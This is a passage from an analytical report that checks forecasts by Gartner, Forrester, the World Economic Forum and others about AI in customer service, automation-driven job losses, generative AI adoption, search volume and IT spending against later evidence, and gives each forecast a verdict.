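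Another 55% of the leaders had kept staffing steady while serving more customers, which can also save money by avoiding hiring. As a rough estimate, if the companies in the 20% cut their agents by 15% on average, and those in the 55% served 10% more customers with the same staff, together they would have saved 8.5% of all agents' work, or about $36 billion at $25,000 per agent. Other improvements would account for some of this saving, so on these assumptions the forecast was at least double the true figure.

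Even staff cuts do not prove that the technology works. Emily Potosky, a Gartner analyst, said in a Gartner release (2026) that organisations were "cutting agents to fund AI", not because AI was ready to take over. In early 2026 only 24% of service leaders could show positive financial returns across their uses of AI. They had put a median of 12% of their 2025 budgets into it, a larger share than any other business function Gartner examined.

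| Forecast | Target year | Outcome | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2011: customers manage 85% of the relationship without a person | 2020 | 9% of customers fully resolved their issue by self-service, 2019 | Wrong for problems solved; uninformative for contacts |
| 2015: a third of interactions need a person | 2017 | No matching count | Impossible to judge |
| 2018: 25% of service operations use chatbots | 2020 | More than half had invested by 2018 | Probably right if defined loosely; otherwise impossible to judge |
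| 2022: AI automates 10% of interactions | 2026 | 7% of customers used a chatbot or assistant | Probably too high |
| 2022: $80 billion saved | 2026 | No total; perhaps $36 billion or less | Ratio of about 2 or more, on a rough estimate |
| 2023: 20% of contacts from machine customers | 2026 | No matching count | Very probably too high |

### Klarna

The Swedish payments company Klarna is the best-known case of replacing service staff with a chatbot. In February 2024 it announced that an assistant built with OpenAI's technology had held 2.3 million conversations in its first month, two-thirds of the company's customer service chats. According to the announcement, reproduced in FF News' *Klarna AI assistant handles two-thirds of customer service chats*, the assistant did the equivalent work of 700 full-time agents, customers got an answer in under 2 minutes instead of 11, repeat enquiries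 fell by 25%, and satisfaction matched that for human agents. Fortune (2024) reported that Klarna expected a gain of $40 million.

The figures are Klarna's own, but they are roughly consistent. At 11 minutes each, 2.3 million conversations would take about 420,000 hours, a month's work for about 2,600 people handling one chat at a time. The figure of 700 is therefore believable if a human agent usually handles three or four chats at once. Sequoia Capital's *Klarna CEO Sebastian Siemiatkowski on Getting AI to Do the Work* describes the $40 million as a yearly saving from replacing 700 contractors. That is about $57,000 per contractor, close to the cost per agent that the $80 billion forecast implies. Klarna's savings suggest that this cost is realistic for some companies, but they don't show that it is the world average.

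In May 2025 Klarna began hiring people for customer service again, and its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, said customers should always be able to speak to a human. Kate Leggett, an analyst at Forrester, told CX Dive that customers had complained of generic answers and that Klarna was almost "the poster child for bad AI deployment". Leggett also noted that Klarna had made the cuts while preparing to sell shares to the public, when a company especially wants to look efficient.

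The later results are better than that verdict suggests. In November 2025 Siemiatkowski said that the assistant was doing the work of 853 agents and had saved $60 million. Klarna's quarterly spending on customer service and operations had risen by 19% in a year, from $42 million to $50 million, but the number of active customers had grown by 32%, so the cost per customer fell by about 10%. Klarna seems to have automated a large share of simple enquiries and then found that it had cut too many of the people who handled the difficult ones.

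### Forecasts for 2027 to 2030

Gartner (2025) predicted in March 2025 that by 2029 agentic AI would resolve 80% of common customer service issues without human help, reducing operating costs by 30%. Agentic AI can answer questions and also carry out tasks, such as cancelling a membership. Vendors have begun to use this forecast as they used the earlier 85% forecast. The chatbot company Yellow.ai, for example, puts it at the top of *What Gartner® Says About Agentic AI’s Impact on Customer Service*, a page offering Gartner's research to potential customers.

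The forecast does not define "common". Some companies may already have reached 80% if the word covers only password resets and delivery queries, but the forecast is far more ambitious if it covers the issues that make up most of a contact centre's work, including billing disputes. The 14% and 36% that customers reported in 2023 are a poor guide to 2029, because few companies then had chatbots that could carry out tasks. But customers would also have to use the new systems, and better AI has not yet made company chatbots more popular. Managers were doubtful too. When Gartner (2025) asked 265 service leaders in spring 2025 to rank technologies by value, AI agents were outside the top ten both for the present and for two years ahead.

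The promised 30% saving is hard to reconcile with Gartner's later forecasts. In March 2026 it predicted that more than half of customer service organisations would double their technology spending by 2028 without an equivalent reduction in staff, which implies that their total costs would rise. In 2022 Gartner had put labour at up to 95% of a contact centre's costs. A centre that spends $95 of every $100 on labour and $5 on technology would have to cut labour costs to $60, or by 37%, to double its technology spending and still save 30% overall.

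Gartner has also predicted that each problem resolved by generative AI will cost more than $3 by 2030, because data centres will cost more, AI companies will stop subsidising prices and the tasks will be harder. This only partly conflicts with the 2029 forecast, because AI at $3 could still save money for a company whose human contacts cost $8, though not for one with cheaper offshore agents. In the same release, Gartner forecast that new rules on the right to speak to a human will increase the number of contacts handled by people by 30% by 2028.

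Several other recent forecasts are about staff cuts:

- Half of organisations that expected to reduce their service workforce significantly will abandon those plans by 2027, according to Gartner (2025).
- No Fortune 500 company will have eliminated human customer service by 2028, according to Gartner (2025).
- Half of companies that attributed staff cuts to AI will rehire people for similar work under different job titles by 2027, according to Gartner (2026).

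The Fortune 500 forecast is very likely to be right, but it is of little use to a company because it would come true even if each firm kept only one complaints desk. The forecast about rehiring is hard to check because companies constantly hire service staff to replace those who leave, and a scorer would have to decide which new jobs were old ones under a new name.

The forecast of abandoned plans is more useful, but the evidence so far is mixed. Klarna partly reversed its cuts, and in a March 2025 poll 95% of 163 service leaders planned to keep human agents, though a company can keep some agents and still cut most of them. Gartner's *Customer Service and Support Leaders Must Prioritize Blending Human Strengths with AI* (2025) reports that over 80% of organisations expected to have fewer agents within 18 months. Two weeks earlier, Gartner had publicised the same autumn 2025 survey with the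 headline that "only 20%" had made cuts.

Gartner (2026) found that 63% of the leaders were reducing staff gradually by not replacing people who left, while 31% had made or were planning layoffs up to early 2027. A company that switches from layoffs to gradual reduction might say it has abandoned its plan and still end up with just as few agents. Scoring the forecast would require asking the same organisations in 2027 how many agents they had intended to cut and how many had gone.

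## Automation and the number of jobs lost

In *The Shape of Automation for Men and Management* (1965), Herbert Simon, an economist and one of the founders of AI research, wrote that machines would be "capable, within twenty years, of doing any work a man can do". They were nowhere near this in 1985, and more than forty years later they still can't do some manual work, such as rewiring an old house. But Simon did not expect mass unemployment, because he thought people would move into whatever work they did best relative to machines. This view held up better, as the number of Americans in work rose from 71 million in 1965 to 107 million in 1985.

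Many later forecasters estimated what machines could do, and their readers mistook these estimates for predictions of how many people employers would need.

### How Frey and Osborne reached 47%

The best-known modern estimate, from Frey and Osborne's *The Future of Employment* (2013), is that 47% of US jobs are at high risk of automation. The two Oxford researchers began with O*NET, a US Department of Labor database that describes the tasks and skills of each occupation. It had usable data on 702 occupations, which together accounted for 138 million jobs.

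Frey and Osborne, with a group of machine learning researchers, read the descriptions of 70 occupations and labelled each one 1 (automatable) or 0 (not). An occupation got a 1 only if they thought state-of-the-art equipment could do all of its tasks, given enough data. They labelled only the occupations they felt most sure about.

A statistical model then extended the labels to the rest. For every occupation it used nine O*NET ratings of things that computers did badly, such as handling small objects, having original ideas and persuading people. From the 70 examples, the model learned how the ratings went with the labels. It then gave each occupation a score, f, and converted it to a probability:

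probability = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−f)

A score of 0 gives a 50% probability of automation, and a score of about 0.85 gives 70%. Frey and Osborne counted every job in an occupation above 70% as high risk. Those occupations accounted for 47% of US employment, or about 65 million jobs.

Strictly, the probability is the chance that the researchers would have labelled an occupation automatable had they considered it. They tested the model by training it on half of the labelled occupations and checking whether it reproduced their labels for the other half. It did this well, which shows that it could predict their opinions, but not that the opinions were right. Frey and Osborne did not estimate how many employers would buy the machines or how many new jobs would appear. They wrote that the high-risk occupations were potentially automatable "over some unspecified number of years, perhaps a decade or two".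 The 47% is therefore an estimate of potential automation, and it cannot be judged right or wrong.

Frey and Osborne were more definite about the limits of the technology. They thought computers were unlikely to replace people within a decade or two in occupations that need creative or social intelligence. An illustrative chart in their paper shows dishwashers as easier to automate than public relations specialists. Ten years later, language models could draft a passable press release, and restaurants still paid people to wash dishes. So their ranking of occupations may be as doubtful as their total.

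### The task-based reply

Frey and Osborne's method scores whole occupations, so it gives the same probability of automation to a bookkeeper who works alone with invoices and one who spends most of the day talking to clients. In *The Risk of Automation for Jobs in OECD Countries*, Arntz, Gregory and Zierahn-Weilage (2016) calculated a probability for each worker instead. They used an international survey that asks adults what they do at work, and estimated how those tasks were related to Frey and Osborne's probabilities.

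By this method, only 9% of jobs were automatable on average across 21 members of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. The share ranged from 6% in Korea to 12% in Austria. Bookkeeping clerks show why the figure fell so far. Frey and Osborne gave them a 98% probability of automation, but only 24% of those surveyed did their jobs without group work or face-to-face contact. The World Economic Forum's *A robot is coming for your job?* (2016) brought the 9% figure to a wider audience, ten months after the Forum had forecast a net loss of 5 million jobs.

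The lower figure is a more believable count of the jobs that machines could take over completely, but it is not independent evidence, because Arntz and colleagues used probabilities derived from the same 70 labels. Both figures also depend on the 70% cut-off. A later OECD study of 32 countries, described by beSpacific, found that 14% of jobs had at least a 70% chance of automation and another 32% had a chance between 50% and 70%. Lowering the cut-off to 50% would raise the share from 14% to 46%, almost the same as Frey and Osborne's figure.

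### How estimates became predictions

Journalists usually turned these estimates into forecasts by dropping a word or two. beSpacific said machines could do 47% of jobs "over the next decade or two", omitting the original's "unspecified" and "perhaps". ITPro's *By 2020, AI will create more jobs than it eliminates* reported that Oxford researchers had "predicted" that 35% of UK jobs were at risk.

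The McKinsey Global Institute's 2017 report *Jobs Lost, Jobs Gained* estimated that automation could displace between "almost zero" and a third of work activities by 2030, depending partly on the country, according to Campus Technology's *The Future of Work When Machines Take It Over* (2018). The top of the range corresponded to about 800 million workers, and the BBC's headline was that robots would "take 800 million jobs by 2030". The estimate will be hard to call wrong even in 2030, because the range is so wide.

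Forecasters also made their own claims more definite. The World Economic Forum wrote in *The Future of Jobs Report 2018* that 75 million jobs "may be displaced" by 2022 and that readers should treat the estimate with caution. In its 2018 press release, *Machines Will Do More Tasks Than Humans by 2025*, the Forum wrote that 75 million jobs "will be displaced".

### Why lost jobs are hard to count

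Forecasts with dates predict either gross displacement, meaning all the jobs that machines eliminate, or the net change once new jobs are added. Governments measure total employment well, but they seldom record why a job disappeared. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics counts roughly 7 million jobs lost at shrinking and closing private workplaces in an ordinary quarter, while other workplaces usually add slightly more. Some of these losses are seasonal, but at that rate, losses from all causes add up to a third of all US jobs in less than two years. Every two years the Bureau also asks people who lost long-held jobs why they lost them. The main answers it offers, none of which identifies automation, are that the workplace closed or moved, that there was not enough work, or that the employer abolished the position.

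Forecasts of gross job losses are almost impossible to check. A forecast of the net change in jobs can be compared with total employment, but only if the predicted change is large enough to stand out from the effects of recessions, pandemics and population growth.

### Gartner's and Forrester's forecasts

At a conference in October 2014, Gartner's head of research, Peter Sondergaard, said that "one in three jobs will be converted" to software, robots or other smart machines by 2025. Barajas (2014) quotes him under the headline *Smart robots will take over a third of jobs by 2025*, which changes "converted" to "take over". Channel Daily News (2014) misprinted the year as 2015, but also reported Gartner's clarification that the predictions were more about a changing relationship between people and machines.

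US employers had about 139 million people on their payrolls in 2014 and about 158 million in 2025. If "converted" means that a third of jobs would disappear without replacement, the forecast was far off. If it means that software would change a third of jobs, the forecast may well be right, but the same would have been true of most decades since the 1980s. Gartner's press release on the speech, *Every Business Unit Becoming a Technology Startup* (2014), omits the claim but includes a forecast that by 2018 digital businesses would need 50% fewer "business process workers" and create a 500% boost in "digital jobs". Nobody can check either figure, because Gartner didn't define the two groups or give starting numbers.

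A year earlier Gartner had predicted that by 2020 job losses from digitisation would cause social unrest and "a quest for new economic models" in rich countries. Lundquist (2013), in *Gartner’s Rankings on New Technology Adoption Get a Reality Check*, rated this 4 out of 5 for likelihood, partly because there is always some unrest among workers, which also makes the prediction hard to score. In 2019 US unemployment was at its lowest for half a century, so digitisation had not caused a general shortage of work.

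One of Gartner's forecasts turned out well. *Top Predictions for IT Organizations and Users for 2016 and Beyond* (2015) predicted that a "robo-boss" would supervise more than 3 million workers by 2018. Gartner meant software that uses measures of output and customer ratings to make decisions that only human managers could make before. Uber's app fits this description well, since it assigns trips and removes drivers with low ratings. Uber had 3.9 million drivers at the end of 2018, and its Chinese rival Didi had millions more. Many drove only a few hours a week, and Uber did not consider them employees, but the forecast was about "workers", who need not be employees. If the drivers count, the forecast was right and probably too low.

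In the same list, Gartner forecast that machines would write 20% of business content by 2018, including shareholder reports, legal documents and press releases. Nobody measured the share, but it was very probably far smaller, because writing software of the time mostly filled templates with data such as company earnings or sports results. For press releases, the forecast was about six years early. Weixin Liang and colleagues estimated in 2025 that language models had written or substantially altered as much as 24% of the text in corporate press releases by late 2024.

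Gartner turned optimistic in December 2017, when *By 2020, Artificial Intelligence Will Create More Jobs Than It Eliminates* forecast 2.3 million jobs created and 1.8 million eliminated in 2020, with net gains reaching 2 million in 2025. The Hindu reported the 1.8 million as losses by 2019. For 2018, Gartner expected 768,000 new jobs and 943,000 lost. These numbers are too small to detect in global employment. The net gain of 500,000 forecast for 2020 is about 0.015% of the world's 3.3 billion jobs, and the International Labour Organization estimated that the pandemic left 114 million fewer people in work that year than in 2019.

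Gartner also forecast that AI would disrupt cashiers' jobs through 2022 but that retailers would fail to replace sales staff with it. That looks right, since many shops installed self-service checkouts but no large chain replaced its sales staff with AI.

Forrester made the clearest forecast of job losses, writing in 2016 that automation would eliminate a "net 6% of US jobs" by 2021, with 11% lost and 5% created. The word "net" also appears in its press release, *IoT, AI, AR, And VR Will Change The Tech World By 2021*, but The Next Web's *Robots will 'steal' six percent of US jobs by 2021* (2016) left it out. International Business Times gave the loss as 8.6 million jobs, as many as there are in Florida.

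Forrester's forecast that automation would remove a net 8.6 million US jobs by 2021 was very probably wrong. Payroll employment averaged 144.3 million in 2016, 150.9 million in 2019 and 146.3 million in 2021, when it had not fully recovered from the pandemic. It might have grown even more without automation, but for the forecast to be right, it would have had to be 8.6 million higher in 2021. That is as many as the average number of unemployed Americans that year, so almost everyone looking for work would have had to find it.

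Forrester's later report *Automation Will Displace 24.7 Million Jobs And Add 14.9 Million Jobs* forecasts a similar net loss, 9.8 million US jobs or about 7%, by the later date of 2027. Employment has grown by more than 10 million since 2017, although the deadline has not yet passed.

### The World Economic Forum's surveys

The World Economic Forum bases its figures on what large employers expect. Its *Five Million Jobs by 2020* (2016) forecast that 15 major economies would lose as many as 7.1 million jobs between 2015 and 2020 and gain 2.1 million. The net loss of 5 million was about 0.25% of the roughly 2 billion workers in those economies, spread over five years. The forecast also included redundancies that were not due to automation. *The Future of Jobs* (2016), also from the Forum, reports that 371 companies answered the survey and describes the outlook for employment in most industries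 as "modestly positive".

The forecast change in jobs is too small to test, because it can't be separated from the effects of population change and the pandemic. China alone had about 12 million fewer people in work in 2020 than in 2015, as its working-age population shrank. The survey implied that the United States and the UK would gain more jobs than they lost, and both did until 2020.

The companies surveyed for the Forum's 2018 report together employed 15 million people and expected to lose 0.98 million jobs and add 1.74 million by 2022. The Forum multiplied both numbers by about 76 to estimate the totals for large non-farm firms worldwide, which gave 75 million jobs lost and 133 million gained. An error of 10,000 jobs in the survey therefore becomes an error of about 760,000 in the global estimate.

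The 2020 figures are harder to follow. The World Economic Forum's *The Future of Jobs Report 2020* reports that companies expected declining roles to shrink by 6.4% of their workforce by 2025 and emerging roles to grow by 5.7%. That suggests more jobs lost than gained, yet the Forum estimated that 85 million would be lost and 97 million gained. If 6.4% equals 85 million, the total workforce is 1.3 billion, but if 5.7% equals 97 million, it is 1.7 billion. The Forum may have adjusted for growth or for the mix of countries, but the chapter does not mention either adjustment.

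The NZ Herald noted how much the forecast had worsened in two years. In 2016 the Forum forecast a net loss of 5 million jobs. Its forecast changed to a net gain of 58 million in 2018 and 12 million in 2020, then to a net loss of 14 million in 2023. The surveys covered different countries and periods, but a planner who relied on the latest edition would still have switched between expecting losses and expecting gains twice in seven years.

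The Forum's forecasts about tasks are easier to score because it repeated the question in later surveys. In 2018 companies estimated that machines did 29% of work, measured in hours, and expected 42% by 2022. The World Economic Forum's *The Future of Jobs Report 2023* (2023) gives the actual share as 34%, so the forecast was 8 points too high and the increase was less than half of what companies had expected. The 2023 report also says that the share had risen by only one point since 2020, when companies had expected it to reach 47% within five years.

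In 2018 the World Economic Forum forecast that machines would do more than half of current work tasks by 2025. According to *WEF Future of Jobs Report 2025 Highlights*, employers now estimate that 22% of tasks are done mainly by technology, 47% mainly by people, and 30% by a combination of the two. The forecast is right only if the shared tasks are counted as done by machines.

| Forecast | Target year | Evidence | Verdict |
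|---|---|---|---|
| Gartner, 2014: one in three jobs "converted" | 2025 | US payroll jobs rose from 139 million to about 158 million | Wrong if it means jobs lost; otherwise impossible to judge |
| Gartner, 2015: robo-bosses for over 3 million workers | 2018 | Uber had 3.9 million drivers | Right if drivers count |
| Gartner, 2015: machines write 20% of business content | 2018 | No count; up to 24% of press release text in 2024 | Very probably wrong; about six years early for press releases |
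| Forrester, 2016: net 6% of US jobs eliminated | 2021 | US payroll jobs rose from 144.3 million to 146.3 million | Very probably wrong |
| World Economic Forum, 2016: net loss of 5 million in 15 economies | 2020 | Pandemic and demographic changes far larger | Impossible to judge |
| Gartner, 2017: 2.3 million jobs created by AI, 1.8 million eliminated | 2020 | 114 million fewer people in work than in 2019 | Impossible to judge |
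| McKinsey Global Institute, 2017: almost zero to a third of work activities displaced | 2030 | Date not reached | Open |
| World Economic Forum, 2018: 75 million jobs lost, 133 million gained | 2022 | No matching count | Impossible to judge |
| World Economic Forum, 2018: machines do 42% of work | 2022 | 34% in the 2023 report | 8 points too high |
| World Economic Forum, 2020: 85 million jobs lost, 97 million gained | 2025 | No matching count | Impossible to judge |

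### Were they only warnings?

Defenders argue that these figures were meant to measure exposure or prompt action, so comparing them with employment misses the point. Frey and Osborne made this argument in 2018, writing that readers had wrongly taken their estimate to mean an employment apocalypse. The defence works for their original paper, which left the period open and did not forecast employment, and it also works for Arntz and colleagues.

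The defence that a forecast was a useful warning is less convincing for the World Economic Forum, whose own surveys suggest that machines took over fewer tasks than companies expected. The Forum did call its 2016 report "a call to action", and a warning can be useful because people respond and prevent the harm. But if retraining had saved the jobs, machines should have taken over tasks about as fast as companies expected while workers moved to new roles.

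The defence fails for Gartner's 2014 forecast and Forrester's 2016 forecast, because both companies gave a date and a share of jobs, and both wrote or said "will".

### Whether high-risk occupations shrank

A measure of exposure can still be tested by checking whether the occupations it rates as risky do worse than others. Alexandre Georgieff and Anna Milanez did this for the OECD in *What happened to jobs at high risk of automation?* (2021), using employment in 21 countries from 2012 to 2019. Employment grew in every country, and it grew faster in countries that started with higher average risk. Within countries, it grew by 6% in high-risk occupations and by 18% in low-risk ones.

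The ratings gave some indication of which occupations would grow slowly, but high-risk jobs as a group did not disappear. If each group had started with half of all workers, the high-risk share would have fallen from 50% to about 47% in seven years. Even that decline may not be due to automation, because high-risk occupations tend to employ people with less education, and the number of such workers was falling as older generations retired.

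In *Growth trends for selected occupations considered at risk from automation* (2022), Michael Handel of the US Bureau of Labor Statistics took occupations that commentators had often named as threatened by AI and robots and compared their recent growth with their earlier trends. If a new wave of automation had arrived, job losses in these occupations should have accelerated, but Handel found little sign that they had.

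### AI and jobs since 2022

These tests end before generative AI spread through offices. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), by Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen of Stanford University, covers the later period. It uses monthly records from ADP, the largest US payroll company, to compare workers of different ages in occupations with more and less exposure to AI. From late 2022 to mid-2025, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed occupations, such as software development and customer service, fell by 13% relative to less exposed ones. Employment of older workers in the same occupations held steady or grew.

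Because the economists compared workers within the same firms, a firm's general troubles cannot explain the gap, but other causes might. Advertised vacancies for software developers began falling in 2022, before ChatGPT appeared, as interest rates rose and technology companies ended their rapid pandemic hiring. The gap remained when the economists left out technology firms and computing jobs, so those changes are less likely to explain all of it.

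Studies of the whole workforce have found much less. In October 2025 the Budget Lab at Yale University and the Brookings Institution reported no discernible disruption in the 33 months after ChatGPT's release. The mix of US occupations was changing only slightly faster than it had in the early years of the internet. In Denmark, Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard linked surveys of 25,000 workers in 11 exposed occupations to official records of pay and hours. Workers who used chatbots reported saving about 3% of their time, but the economists could rule out average effects on earnings or hours larger than about 1% as of 2024.

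These findings are compatible with the Stanford study. People aged 22 to 25 hold fewer than one in ten US jobs. If two-fifths of those jobs are in exposed occupations, a 13% fall in that two-fifths amounts to about 0.5% of all employment, which is easy to miss in national totals but serious for new graduates.

Maxim Massenkoff and Peter McCrory of the AI company Anthropic reached a similar result in March 2026, in *Labor market impacts of AI*. They measured exposure both by what AI could do in theory and by what people used Anthropic's Claude models for at work. They found no systematic rise in unemployment among the most exposed workers since late 2022. But the rate at which 22- to 25-year-olds started jobs in exposed occupations had fallen by about 14%, though this result was barely statistically significant. Anthropic sells the technology, but it is not obvious which result would benefit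 it more.

Employers in the United States attributed about 55,000 job cuts to AI in 2025, only 5% of all the cuts they announced, according to the outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas. The true number could be higher or lower, since some companies avoid blaming AI and others find it a flattering reason for cuts they would have made anyway. The count also leaves out the change that the two studies of young workers point to, because a company can stop hiring graduates without laying anyone off.

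## Generative AI and AI agents in companies

Generative AI produces text, images, code or sound on request. An AI agent uses a generative AI model and other tools to carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and within a year analyst firms, consultancies and banks were publishing forecasts of how generative AI would affect companies. Several of those forecasts have now reached their target dates. AI models have improved faster than almost anyone expected, and some of the forecasts were too low, whereas most forecasts about headsets and the metaverse were far too high.

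### The share of companies using it

In October 2023, Gartner (2023) predicted that by 2026 more than 80% of enterprises would have used generative AI models or deployed applications that contain them, up from less than 5% in 2023.

The official US figures are much lower. Every two weeks, the Census Bureau asks businesses whether they have used AI in the previous two weeks. The share that had used it rose from 17.3% in November 2025 to 25.0% on 1 November 2026, according to results reproduced in Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*. The forecast was 55 points above the November 2026 figure. Larger firms use AI more. Willison (2026) calculates an average of 40.7% for firms with at least 250 employees over six surveys ending in early October, in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*.

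The Bureau has changed its question twice, so the figures are not one continuous series. The Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) explains that the Bureau first asked about AI used "in producing goods or services" to exclude simple tasks such as drafting emails. *AI and Employment* (Tabarrok, 2026) reports that the share on that question rose from 3.7% in September 2023 to about 10% in late 2025. In November 2025 the Bureau began asking about any business function, and the share jumped to about 18%. In October 2026, following an executive order, it replaced "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence", which made little difference to the answers.

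Other surveys give much higher numbers. Allen (2026), in *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*, a note for the Federal Reserve, compares three of them at the end of 2025:

| Who answered | What the survey measured | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Businesses (Census Bureau) | Firms using any AI | 18% |
| Individuals | Workers using generative AI for work | 41% |
| Executives | Workers whose firm uses language models | 54% |
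| Executives | Workers whose firm uses any AI | 78% |

Part of the difference comes from counting workers instead of firms. If a town has one company with 900 employees that uses AI and nine shops with ten employees each that do not, 10% of its firms use AI but 91% of its workers are employed by a firm that does. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, weights the answers to the Bureau's survey by employment, and the share using AI rises only from 18% to 32%, still 46 points below the executives' answers. Allen thinks such differences in who is counted explain most of the gap between the surveys, but this result suggests they may explain less. Allen also suggests other reasons, including that businesses may still take the Bureau's question to mean substantial use, and that senior executives may feel pressure to say they use AI.

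Gartner did not define "enterprise", which in the software trade usually means a large organisation. Its forecast counts any enterprise that has ever used a model, so a trial by one department, or perhaps one employee, would be enough. If 41% of workers use generative AI and those users were spread evenly across firms, the chance that nobody in a firm of 20 used it would be about 1 in 38,000. The forecast, as loosely worded, is therefore probably right for large organisations. It would be wrong if it covered firms of all sizes or required regular use.

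Gartner's starting figure of "less than 5%" was too low for large organisations, though it was close to the Census Bureau's figure for firms of all sizes. In the last quarter of 2023, as Gartner was announcing the forecast, 29% of 644 respondents to a Gartner survey said their organisations had deployed generative AI (Gartner, 2024). A client who read the forecast as growth from 5% to 80% would have expected a much sharper change than large companies went through.

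Companies have been good at forecasting their own AI use a few months ahead. Around the start of 2026, 22% of US firms told the Census Bureau that they expected to be using AI within six months. Between mid-May and late July, 21% to 22% of firms were using it.

### Abandoned projects

In July 2024, Gartner (2024) predicted that by the end of 2025 companies would abandon at least 30% of generative AI projects after a proof of concept, a small trial to see whether an idea works. It blamed poor data, weak risk controls, rising costs and unclear value, and said some kinds of project cost between $5 million and $20 million.

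The forecast was probably right, although no register of such projects exists to check it against. In 2025, S&P Global Market Intelligence surveyed about 1,000 companies in North America and Europe and found that the average company had scrapped 46% of its AI trials before wide adoption. The survey covered all types of AI, so it is not an exact match for the forecast.

The forecast was also easy to get right. A Gartner survey published in 2022, before ChatGPT, had found that only 54% of AI projects got from pilot to production. With 46% already falling short, "at least 30%" would come true even if generative AI projects succeeded considerably more often than earlier ones. A 30% failure rate would have been an improvement, though many readers took the forecast as a sign that generative AI was disappointing companies.

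The same release also contained much rosier figures from Gartner's late-2023 survey of 822 business leaders, in which early adopters reported average gains of 15.8% in revenue and 22.6% in productivity. Companies in general have not seen gains like these. For *Firm Data on AI*, Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026) surveyed executives at nearly 6,000 firms in the United States, the UK, Germany and Australia. (The team includes the three economists whose telework forecast was the closest.) They found that 69% of firms used AI, but 89% of executives said it had not affected their firm's productivity over the previous three years. The executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4% on average over the next three. Early adopters are not typical companies, and Gartner warned that the benefits varied widely, but most firms that budgeted for a 22.6% productivity gain would have greatly overestimated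 the benefit.

### The claim that 95% saw no return

In the summer of 2025 the press widely reported a much more pessimistic figure. *The GenAI Divide*, a report from Project NANDA at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, reported that 95% of organisations were "getting zero return" from generative AI, despite $30 billion to $40 billion of investment. Fortune's headline was that 95% of generative AI pilots were failing.

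Project NANDA's researchers interviewed people at 52 organisations, surveyed 153 senior leaders at four conferences and reviewed more than 300 publicly announced AI projects. They reported that 60% of organisations had evaluated a tool built for a particular task, 20% had piloted one and 5% had put one into production with a marked effect on productivity or profit. The 95% figure covers all the other organisations, including those that had not evaluated such a tool.

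Most of the 95% had therefore never run a pilot. Of the 20% that had, a quarter succeeded, so the failure rate for pilots was 75% by the report's figures. The report also found that nearly 40% of organisations had deployed general tools such as ChatGPT. It excluded these because they mainly helped individual employees and had no measurable effect on profits.

The sample was also small. If the 5% came from the interviews, it represents about three organisations out of 52. Even in a random sample, that result would be compatible with a true share of about 1% to 16%, and people who attend AI conferences or agree to interviews are not a random sample. The researchers described their figures as "directionally accurate" and based on interviews instead of company accounts. They also had an interest in the diagnosis, because they blamed tools that do not learn or remember and recommended connected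 AI agents, which Project NANDA develops.

Even so, the larger survey of executives also suggests that most companies had gained little from generative AI by early 2026, since nine firms in ten saw no effect on productivity. That is a weaker finding than "zero return", because a tool that saves one team a few hours can pay for itself without changing a firm's sales per employee. The 95% figure is not a sound basis for estimating how many projects failed or predicting how later ones will do.

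### Search engines

In February 2024, Gartner (2024) predicted that "traditional search engine volume will drop 25%" by 2026 as people turned to chatbots. It did not specify a starting year or how volume would be measured.

Early evidence pointed against Gartner's forecast. SparkToro, a market research company, estimated from browsing data that Google searches rose by more than 20% in 2024. They would then have had to fall by more than a third in two years to end up 25% below the 2023 level. Such a fall should have hurt Google's parent company, Alphabet, which earns most of its money from advertising. But Alphabet's revenue rose 15% in 2025 and 23% in the first half of 2026, according to figures Luu collected in *How accurate have Ed Zitron's AI skeptic predictions been?*. Revenue is an imperfect check, since Alphabet also sells cloud computing and can earn more from each search. In Gartner's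 favor, an Apple executive testified in May 2025 that searches in Apple's browser had fallen the month before for the first time, though Google replied that its total was still growing.

Gartner's forecast of a 25% fall in traditional search could still hold, depending on what counts as "traditional". Search Engine Journal objected that Gartner had assumed search engines would stay the same. Google's did change in May 2024, when it began placing AI-written answers above its links. If searches that produce these answers no longer count as traditional, traditional search may well have fallen by 25%. Search Engine Journal also argued that AI answers were too expensive to replace ordinary search, which proved a worse prediction than Gartner's.

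Gartner was advising marketers, who care more about visits to their websites than about the number of searches, and its forecast was a better guide to visits. The Pew Research Center found in 2025 that people clicked on an ordinary result in 8% of searches with an AI summary and 15% of those without one. A marketer who prepared for fewer visitors from Google would have been right, although Gartner gave the wrong reason for the decline.

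### Spending forecasts and their revisions

Gartner's forecasts of total spending on information technology have been accurate. In October 2024, Gartner (2024) forecast $5.74 trillion for 2025, about 3% more than the $5.58 trillion it now estimates was spent. Most of this spending hardly changes from year to year, so the total is fairly easy to forecast.

Spending on data centre systems, which includes the servers that run AI, is much harder. Gartner raised its forecast for 2026 three times during the year:

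| Forecast published | Data centre systems, 2026 | Growth on 2025 | All IT, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2026 | $653 billion | 32% | $6.16 trillion |
| April 2026 | $788 billion | 56% | $6.32 trillion |
| July 2026 | $822 billion | 63% | $6.37 trillion |
| October 2026 | About $878 billion | About 74% | About $6.39 trillion |

These figures come from Gartner's releases in February (Gartner, 2026), April (Gartner, 2026) and July (Gartner, 2026), and from a report of its October forecast by the Chinese news site Ifeng (2026). The October figure for 2026 is calculated from the 2027 total and growth rate in that report. If the October figure is right, the February forecast, made with more than ten months of the year left, was 0.74 times the actual amount. IDC's forecasts of headset shipments made at the same time of year were typically too high by a factor of 1.5.

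Part of the increase comes from higher prices. Gartner said in October that memory prices had more than doubled in twelve months and that server prices had risen as a result. A company that spends 30% more on servers may therefore increase the number it buys by far less than 30%. The forecast was too low on server spending, but it was less wrong about how many servers would be installed.

Gartner's broader forecast, for total global AI spending, has risen less sharply. Its 2026 figure rose from $2.52 trillion in January (Gartner, 2026) to $2.59 trillion in May (Gartner, 2026) and $2.7 trillion in September, as reported by Kitson (2026). Gartner also raised its 2027 forecast from $3.49 trillion in May to $4 trillion in November.

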